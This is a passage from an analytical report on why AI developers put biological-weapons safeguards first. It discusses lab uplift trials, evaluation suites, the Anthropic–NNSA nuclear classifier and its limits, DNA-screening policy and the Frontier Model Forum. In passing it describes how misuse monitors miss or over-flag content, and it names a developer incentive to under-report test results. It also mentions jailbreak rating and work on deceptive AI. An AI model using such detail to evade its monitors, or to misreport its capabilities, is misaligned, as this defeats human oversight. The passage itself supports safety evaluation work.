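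If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better advice on the DNA task would not have ensured that people finished the core sequence, since only four of the 12 who completed that task did so. The analysis shows that practical skill was not the only obstacle, but it does not establish how much help better models would have given.

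Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift, which is reasonable for the step they studied. A new trial would still have to test whether better answers make novices more successful in the lab.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. The tasks concern drug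 discovery and genomics rather than weapons, and each agent attempted each task only once.

In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Both tests concern laboratory work, but an agent can complete either without anyone doing an experiment. Scientists' experience also suggests that the gap persists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

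### What the critics and SecureBio disagree about

The critics' strongest argument is that developers have measured an early part of a weapons project and drawn conclusions about the whole. Peppin and colleagues argued that popular concerns about AI and biological risk lacked adequate scientific support. They found no study that connected better access to information with success in the later stages. They wanted researchers to examine the whole chain, from intention through materials and laboratory work to release, and to pay more attention to specialised biological models.

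Peppin and colleagues wrote before the Claude 4 trial and the February 2026 studies. Their finding that models gave no significant help with information no longer holds, because Zhang and colleagues measured a large benefit. Their warning that information is only one step looks stronger after the laboratory trial. The early experiments found no significant effect, but this did not show that the effect was zero, and Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that those studies were small and exploratory.

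Ho and Berg share many of these criticisms but reach a different conclusion about safeguards. In June 2025 they examined the biological testing of eight developers and found that it did not provide strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to build a weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the same tests could not rule out the danger. They also warned that developers might have an incentive to test too little or report low results to avoid the burden of safeguards, and suggested placing more trust in outside evaluators.

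SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends computer tests by ranking them among other kinds of evidence, with theoretical arguments at the bottom, then computer tests, then laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses at the top. A new computer test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and developers can rerun it on each new model for a fraction of that. A laboratory trial large enough to be convincing costs millions and takes so long that researchers might repeat it once a year at most.

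SecureBio makes such tests and so has an interest in defending them, but it also lists their defects, such as developers suppressing scores, test answers leaking into training data, and testers failing to bring out everything a model can do. It proposes using laboratory trials to learn which scores on computer-based tests predict practical uplift, then relying on those scores between trials. The transcript analysis is a first attempt at this.

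The proposal is sensible, but SecureBio lists ruling out danger as one of the main uses of computer tests, and frontier models now pass too many of them for the results to do that. The tests can still show which of two models knows more, but not whether either would make a difference to an attacker. Ruling out danger therefore requires harder tests or the expensive trials that computer tests were meant to make less necessary.

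### Measuring biology and other misuse

A computer can host both a cyberattack and its target, so a tester can let a model find a weakness, break into a system and take a planted file, then check whether it succeeded. But biological tests have to replace at least the most dangerous steps with something harmless. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that biological testing is harder than cyber testing for this kind of reason, according to OODA Loop's brief on the report, *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*.

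The table compares how far researchers can measure each kind of misuse. The entries for fraud and for cyberattacks on live defences are inferences rather than published findings.

| Kind of misuse | What researchers can measure directly | What is slow or impossible to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether a model completes an attack on a test system | How it would do against defenders who notice and respond |
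| Biological weapons | Knowledge, troubleshooting and the quality of written plans | Whether someone could obtain materials, succeed in a laboratory and remain undetected |
| Persuasion | Changes in volunteers' opinions and small donations | Lasting effects on a society |
| Fraud | Whether volunteers find a message convincing | How much money real victims would lose |
| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge of published science | Help with classified work, which most outside testers cannot check |

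Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stricter safeguards to biology in 2025 and extended them to cyber in 2026. If they had ranked dangers by how well they could measure them, cyber should have come first, because it is easier to measure. Someone who thinks measurability explains the order could reply that cyber tests were informative enough to show that the earlier models were still below the threshold. OpenAI reached that conclusion about ChatGPT agent's cyber abilities on the same day that it took precautions in biology.

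That reply reverses the original charge, because it means biology got its safeguards when tests could not settle the question. The tests still had to be good enough to raise the suspicion. Written questions and planning exercises did that cheaply, while the laboratory evidence that might have removed the suspicion took much longer to collect and was ambiguous.

Biology was also already a priority in 2023, before the Virology Capabilities Test appeared in April 2025. The availability of cheap tests does not seem to make every company worry about biological risk. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they tested for it, although several tests were already public.

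Measurability explains more about why biology stayed first than about why it was ranked first to begin with. A developer can run a set of written questions on every new model and compare the results with the previous model's, which gives staff something to report at each launch. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A subject without such a set of questions has no regular results that could force a decision, even if it causes more harm.

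The streetlight explanation is strongest for what researchers choose to test within biology. They have mostly tested knowledge and planning, which are easier to study than acquiring materials or avoiding detection, and they have concentrated on novices, who are easier to recruit than experts. METR (2026) notes that the Active Site trial addressed only one threat model, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps expert teams design novel weapons would be substantially harder, because experts are scarce and success in original research is difficult to define. Yet many biosecurity specialists worry more about skilled attackers than about beginners, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help for skilled attackers.

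The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all increasing their work on biological testing, access controls and other safeguards. If convenience were the main reason for giving biology priority, developers should instead have started to lose interest once the easy tests stopped giving clear answers.

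## The nuclear classifier, state testing institutes and government demand

A private tester can find out whether a model knows published nuclear science, but not whether it helps with the secret parts of building a bomb. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which the company announced in August 2025. Because the NNSA supplied the knowledge the classifier depends on, the case is a useful test of whether governments led developers to focus their safeguards on weapons of mass destruction.

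### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to assess the risk alone. Anthropic had hired specialists for biology, but many of the people who know which nuclear questions would matter to a bomb-maker work under secrecy rules and can't freely write a test for a company.

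The partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing, so Anthropic could learn what to look for without learning how to build a weapon.

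Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations. They instead used artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from NNSA examples (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made adjustments and repeated the test.

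The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless, and flagging none of 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%. Almost no prompts in real traffic are concerning, so even a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that most flagged conversations were innocent.

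Anthropic found some of these errors by trying the classifier on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, and a real weapons programme would presumably be more careful. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many serious attempts the classifier would miss.

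The nuclear safeguard was also fairly light. Anthropic called it an experimental addition and used it to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, a limited amount according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The biological filters that Anthropic had turned on three months earlier could stop an answer while Claude was writing it.

### Why biology needed less help from the state

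Much of the expertise a developer needs to test for biological misuse is unclassified. Virologists publish their methods, teach them to students and can work as consultants. Gryphon Scientific could therefore write questions for Anthropic in 2023 without needing an agency to clear them, and SecureBio could build its virology test from the knowledge of working scientists. This helps explain why developers had biological tests and filters before nuclear ones, but not why they ranked biology above subjects such as fraud, where the expertise is also unclassified.

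Government interest does not determine how developers rank misuse risks. The US government guards few subjects more closely than nuclear weapons, and it gave Anthropic a year of its specialists' time. Yet Anthropic's 2026 policy has no nuclear threshold, and OpenAI keeps nuclear risk on its list for further research. Anthropic could build a nuclear safeguard because the subject was narrow and the NNSA had done the difficult part. The company did not need to believe that a chatbot user was likely to obtain a bomb.

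Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a large government contractor. A successful project with the Department of Energy could help a company's reputation in Washington. But this motive is a guess, and Anthropic also offered the method to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum.

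The contrast between nuclear and biological weapons is weaker for the most capable attackers, because states also hold some secret biological knowledge, including what they learned from past weapons programmes. A developer mostly doesn't need this knowledge to test whether a model helps beginners, but it may need much more government help to test whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist, as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires.

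### What two US administrations asked for

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave biology special treatment. Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold applied to specialised scientific models rather than chatbots. The order also covered the supply of materials. Under it, the White House science office (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024, which encouraged companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders.

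The order also covered misuse outside biology. It required NIST, the US standards agency, to create guidelines and benchmarks for testing AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A year later Biden asked the Department of Energy and other agencies to test models in classified settings. The NNSA had been testing Claude for about six months by then, so that request cannot have started the project.

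President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The work on weapons and cyber mostly continued.

| Measure | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Required from October 2023 | Ended in January 2025 |
| National testing institute | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Renamed in June 2025; agreements renegotiated; three more companies joined in May 2026 |
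| Nuclear tests of Claude | Began in April 2024 | Led to a classifier in August 2025 |
| Screening of DNA orders | A framework tied to federal research funding, April 2024 | New rules with verification and penalties, November 2026 |

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about helping American companies build AI faster, but its biosecurity section called for requiring federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The requirement would be enforced instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. The plan also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports compulsory screening, found that the administration's research priorities for the 2027 budget also included biosecurity. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research that, according to Nextgov's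 *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), called for monitoring the dangers of AI.

That these measures survived suggests American officials saw biological weapons as a security problem they could treat separately from the dispute over AI regulation. Developers could expect either party to be receptive to concerns about biological risks, which they could not assume for misinformation or bias.

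### The testing institutes and their subjects

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nuclear weapons are probably missing from this list because the tests are unclassified. A focus on "demonstrable" risks also favours dangers that can already be tested, so the streetlight effect may influence governments as well as companies.

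This list matches the forms of misuse that OpenAI had chosen to track two months earlier. Lutnick's department had not yet published its instruction at that time, so OpenAI is unlikely to have copied it, but both could have drawn on the 2023 order or on each other's earlier work.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the government can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also covered national security risks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

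CAISI leads a taskforce on subjects that need secrecy. The taskforce began under Biden with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce was still growing in May 2026. CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but NIST still describes its focus with the same three examples.

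Britain's AI Security Institute has wider interests, and funded the experiments in which AI models out-persuaded champion debaters. Its expanded agreement with Google DeepMind moves from testing towards basic safety research and includes access to proprietary models and data, according to Particle.news' *UK and Google DeepMind Sign AI Pact*. If developers simply protected against whatever their government testers studied, persuasion would have stronger safeguards by now. But funding research is a much weaker form of demand than a rule or a contract.

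### The US rules on synthetic DNA

The strictest American measure against biological misuse applies to laboratories and the companies that sell them DNA, not to AI developers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same rule covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

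NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA) with NIST-verified software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that the software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

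Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also approved, but objected that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it leaves older benchtop machines in use and applies only in the United States. Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The government had already missed its timetable by 15 months. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that guidance for a stage of the earlier standard was still missing less than two weeks before that stage was due to begin.

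The policy of screening gene synthesis orders is much older than AI chatbots. Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups began working to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Suppliers had screening software by the mid-2000s. The first comprehensive federal guidance followed in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. So when AI developers warned about biological weapons in 2023, officials already had a policy they could strengthen.

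Industry wanted the rules as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, support from companies and a series of biosecurity incidents. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that a supplier that screens carefully can lose an order to one that does not. AI developers have a similar interest in making competitors adopt their filters. In June 2026, however, their chief executives signed a letter calling for a law on DNA screening, which would burden AI developers less than a filter requirement.

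### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund biosecurity work together. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money for an independent non-profit, with up to £200 million more from the two companies. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Because this work defends against outbreaks of any origin, most of it would be useful even if no one misused a chatbot.

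The companies' contribution is largely in kind. Anthropic's share, worth up to £100 million, consists of credits for using its models, access and technical help. OpenAI is providing computing and credits worth £100 million, and is also offering model access under Rosalind Biodefense. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, and they bring in users who may later pay. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the government had not named a director, site or start date, or said over what period it would spend its £100 million.

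Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* itemises the wider package, which also funded work outside biology. The government added £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, bringing its spending on biology to £165 million. It also put £130 million into two cyber-defence programmes and gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million. Public spending was thus only moderately tilted towards biology. The companies' £200 million went entirely to the biological lab, so on this occasion the developers favoured biology more clearly than the government did.

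People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Careers like his make it hard to say whether an idea began in a company or in government.

### Whether governments or developers led

In 2023 the developers were at least as active as the officials. Anthropic's work with Gryphon, its briefings and its Senate testimony all came before the October order. Officials had their own reason to listen because they had worried about synthetic DNA for years.

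Anthropic turned on its strictest filters four months after the change of president in January 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. If federal pressure had been holding the biological safeguards in place, they should have weakened after Biden left office. This rough test of government demand counts against the idea that developers needed Biden's order to act. Federal pressure continued under Trump, however, who signed an order on the safety of biological research on 5 May, so the test is weaker evidence about whether developers needed a government that took biological weapons seriously.

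Cyber is a better test of whether government demand explains the focus on biology, because officials asked for work on both at the same time. The White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, NIST's work under the order and CAISI's instructions all covered both subjects. Developers nevertheless gave biology stricter safeguards in 2025 and waited until 2026 to do the same for cyber. Government demand cannot explain that delay, because governments treated the two subjects much alike. The developers' own judgement of what their models could do explains it better, since ChatGPT agent fell below the company's High threshold for cyber in OpenAI's tests in July 2025.

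Some of the pressure came from a non-profit, Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial with novices and also campaigns for DNA screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A funder that pays for evidence and also promotes a policy can influence both developers and officials, and each group may then mistake the other's concern for independent confirmation.

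If the correspondence between Anthropic and the US government from early 2023 became public, it could show who first proposed focusing on biology and whether officials asked for particular safeguards. The details of the testing agreements would also help show whether the government or the developers led, especially if an agency had requested tests in a subject the developer did not want to study.

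Changes in government policy could provide stronger evidence of whether government demand shapes safeguards. If CAISI stopped testing for biological risks and developers kept their filters at full strength, demand would seem to matter little. It would seem powerful if companies built a serious filter against a danger they had neglected until a government demanded protection from it. The closest case so far is the EU's Code of Practice, which covers manipulation, and OpenAI responded to it mainly with monitoring it already did.

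Researchers could also compare companies under the same government. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that xAI had published nothing on whether it tested its models for biological risk, while Anthropic and OpenAI were already using strict safeguards. All three are American, so federal demand alone can't explain the difference. xAI signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026. If it strengthens its biological safeguards over its next few releases, soon after government testers examine its models, and companies without agreements do not, that would be evidence that the state can influence a developer that had shown little interest in such safeguards on its own.

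## The Frontier Model Forum and the evaluators that developers share

xAI may have come to biological testing through a shared supplier before it signed anything with the government. By February 2026, three months before its agreement with CAISI, xAI was among the developers whose model cards or risk policies cited tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, also name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

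If these rivals had each concluded separately that biology was the greatest danger, their agreement would be strong evidence that it is. Suppose an adviser is four times as likely to put biology first if it is the greatest danger as if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds should be 80% confident after one such adviser puts biology first, and more than 98% confident after three who worked separately do. If three companies all repeat the same adviser's conclusion, that person should still be only 80% confident.

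### What the Forum is and who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei's Senate testimony. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit with operating revenue of $3 million in its latest year. Each member has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy or governance.

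The Forum concentrates on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, so persuasion and fraud fall outside its main work. Since March 2025, members have also had an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, such as those in CBRN, offensive cyber and model autonomy.

Members agree partly because of the requirements for joining. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. A developer that thought the risks were exaggerated would have trouble qualifying.

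The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* explicitly aims for a shared understanding of biological threat models, tests and safeguards, and for common approaches to thresholds. Its working group brings members' staff together with outside biosafety experts.

### The Forum's papers on biology

On 12 May 2025, ten days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a paper on when a model becomes dangerous in biology. The paper found that all six Forum members used slight variations on one threshold, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they have.

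The companies' versions, as they stood that month, differ in the details.

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background, money and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not specified in the Forum's summary |
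| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available resources |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled actors at its top level; people with more training at lower levels | Not specified in the Forum's summary |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |

Every version of the shared wording depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledged that developers must judge for themselves how much help that means. Two companies could therefore adopt the same sentence but turn on safeguards a year apart. The members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled attackers, although some also had thresholds for experts.

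The Forum compared policies that its members had already published, so this paper cannot have caused the agreement it described. It could still influence later policies, because it gives companies writing their first policy a standard formula to copy and a list of abilities to test.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) sorts safeguards into five kinds: limiting what a model knows, training it to refuse, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping governments and others defend themselves. The Forum also marked how common each measure was. Refusal training and automated monitoring of prompts and answers appeared in every member's framework. Specially trained classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, appeared in only some. A few ideas were experimental, such as teaching a model false information about dangerous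 procedures.

The taxonomy specified which general safeguards suited biology, something the members had not done in their public frameworks. The Forum also warned that a company's safeguards might become obsolete if other developers trained equally capable models without any. It therefore gave a large role to measures outside the model, including supply chain controls.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers AI agents that operate specialised biological software. It distinguishes between lowering the barriers for beginners and raising the "ceiling of harm" for experts. With an agent, a beginner might no longer need to know which program to use or how to prepare its inputs, while an expert might design something that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum cited recent RAND work in which agents could already choose and run some biological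 tools, and warned that an agent might get around safeguards built into a single tool.

The Forum wrote in this paper that "frontier AI developers" had identified tests for agents as a near-term biosecurity priority. The footnote cites only one document, by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Other developers may well agree, but a reader who skips the footnote would assume that several had said so.

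### Counting the publications

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates in September 2026. Later that year the Forum added *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. The table sorts all 25 publications by the subject in the title.

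| Subject | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cyber alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CBRN and cyber together | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion or fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General methods, model security and other subjects | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Judging by their titles, the Forum published four papers on biological misuse in its first two and a half years and none specifically on cyber misuse. Its only cyber paper before 2026 was about using AI for defence. Titles are a rough guide, since a general paper on thresholds may discuss several dangers. The Forum then turned to cyber misuse at about the same time as its members. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

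The count can't show whether the Forum led its members or followed them. It more likely followed them, because its staff depend on members for money and expertise.

### The shared specialists

Developers also get similar advice because they use the same small group of specialists. The table combines SecureBio's account with developers' documents and published studies.

| Specialist | Who used its work | For what |
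|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Tests cited by all five; advice on Anthropic's threat model; expert testing of ChatGPT agent |
| Gryphon Scientific, later part of Deloitte | Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND | Expert questioning of Anthropic's models in 2023; OpenAI's and RAND's planning experiments; as Deloitte, advice on Anthropic's threat model |
| RAND | Frontier Model Forum | Studies of attack planning and of AI agents, cited in the Forum's biology papers |
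| Signature Science | OpenAI | Checking whether ChatGPT agent helped to design new threats |
| Active Site | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The 2025 laboratory trial, which used models from all three |

Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, carries out broad assessments before releases, and has supplied lists of dangerous biological topics that developers used to filter training data for several frontier models. SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI and takes part in one for the EU's AI Office. If it overlooked a danger, the same gap could appear in a model's training, the developer's tests and a government's check of both.

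Its Virology Capabilities Test was paid for in part by a fund that the Forum's founding companies and several donors set up. Developers reported their models' scores on the test, and speakers cited it throughout a hearing of a House of Representatives committee. In June 2026, the heads of four AI companies told Congress that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions in the virologists' own fields, almost certainly referring to this test.

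Each developer's score comes from its own model's answers, but interpreting the scores relies on the same assumption, that a high score indicates danger. Mueller and Donoughe call the relation between test results and real-world risk an open question, so high scores from ten models don't make that assumption any more certain than a high score from one.

A threat model can spread in the same way. Gryphon's staff helped with Anthropic's early work, OpenAI's first trial and RAND's experiment within about a year. The Frontier Model Forum later cited RAND's study and Sandbrink's 2023 paper to support the novice threshold. An innocent explanation for the repetition is that few people know how biological weapons programmes work, so a company that avoided all of Gryphon's former clients would have to do without much of the available expertise.

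### What OpenAI borrowed

OpenAI is unusually open about drawing on other developers' work. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework credits Meta's framework for part of its selection criteria and notes that OpenAI's Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which record what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also takes feedback, where appropriate, from the Forum and the US government when it assesses which capabilities could cause severe harm.

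The criteria OpenAI borrowed from Meta matter more here than the reporting procedure it borrowed from Anthropic, because the criteria determine which subjects qualify. The reporting procedure would work as well for fraud as for biological weapons. The Forum's feedback could also have affected the choice of subjects, but OpenAI did not disclose what the Forum advised.

The companies still differ despite this borrowing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both belong to the Forum but made opposite decisions on persuasion, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold to match theirs. Members evidently disagree when they see a reason to, so their unanimity on biology is more meaningful. But the Forum had also done far more to build agreement on biology than on persuasion.

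### Who pays for the shared studies

Overlapping funders support much of the shared research. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme, received money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute ran it until the Forum took over in 2025. The fund helped pay for the virology test and also paid the firm Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

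The AI Safety Fund also supported work outside biology. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biosafety tests, methods of assessing dangerous capabilities and work on deceptive AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a second round of more than $5 million for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The work on synthetic content is the closest the Forum's programme has come to addressing fraud and deepfakes.

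The Forum partnered with Sentinel Bio on the 2025 laboratory trial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. Such a board can keep dangerous details private, but it can also leave outsiders with less evidence than the companies have.

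Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports SecureBio with a multi-year grant and funded Sandbrink's doctoral research. As Open Philanthropy, it also recommended a much smaller grant of $18,550 for a public dashboard of models' biology scores, according to Good Ventures' *AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard*.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that these funders do not pay for particular conclusions. Sentinel Bio exists to prevent pandemics and might have welcomed an alarming result, but the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, and the researchers published that finding. Funders have more influence over which questions get expensive studies than over what those studies find. Even the largest trial of its kind on biology could leave the Forum and Sentinel Bio with no evidence about whether biology should rank above fraud.

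### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. Fortune reported that two think tanks organised the letter, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had been before Congress since February.

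*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a signed statement published by the Foundation for American Innovation, called for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify customers. It also called for sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat assembled from several harmless-looking orders. It urged Congress to act that session and states to consider their own rules based on existing guidelines. The federal policy of November 2026 met this request only for federally funded researchers.

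People who disagree about AI could sign the letter because it described the evidence on present-day risk as "genuinely mixed" and based the case for screening on decades of concern about biosecurity. One signatory was Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. His signature is evidence that screening is a good idea, but not that he thinks chatbots make biological weapons the most urgent kind of misuse.

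The letter's other signatories include both founders of Sentinel Bio, Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt and executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Fortune that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Those qualities are good reasons to choose a cause for a joint letter, but they have little to do with how biology compares with other dangers.

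The signatories proposed duties only for companies that sell DNA or make synthesis machines, and none concerning AI models. Screening would catch a customer who had used a model with no safeguards, which no filter at Anthropic or OpenAI can do. A cynic could still conclude that the AI companies had asked Congress to regulate someone else, although leading DNA suppliers wanted the law themselves. A company that sincerely feared biological attack would have signed, but so would one that mainly wanted to avoid regulation, so we can't infer their motives from the letter.

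### Independent confirmation or one copied judgement

The timing supports the case for independent confirmation. Anthropic was working with Gryphon before the Forum existed, and OpenAI's trial framework listed CBRN weapons in December 2023, a year before the Forum's first paper on biology, so the Forum could not have prompted either company's initial concern about biological weapons. Their later policies also differ on baselines, cyber and persuasion, as we would expect if each company made its own judgments.

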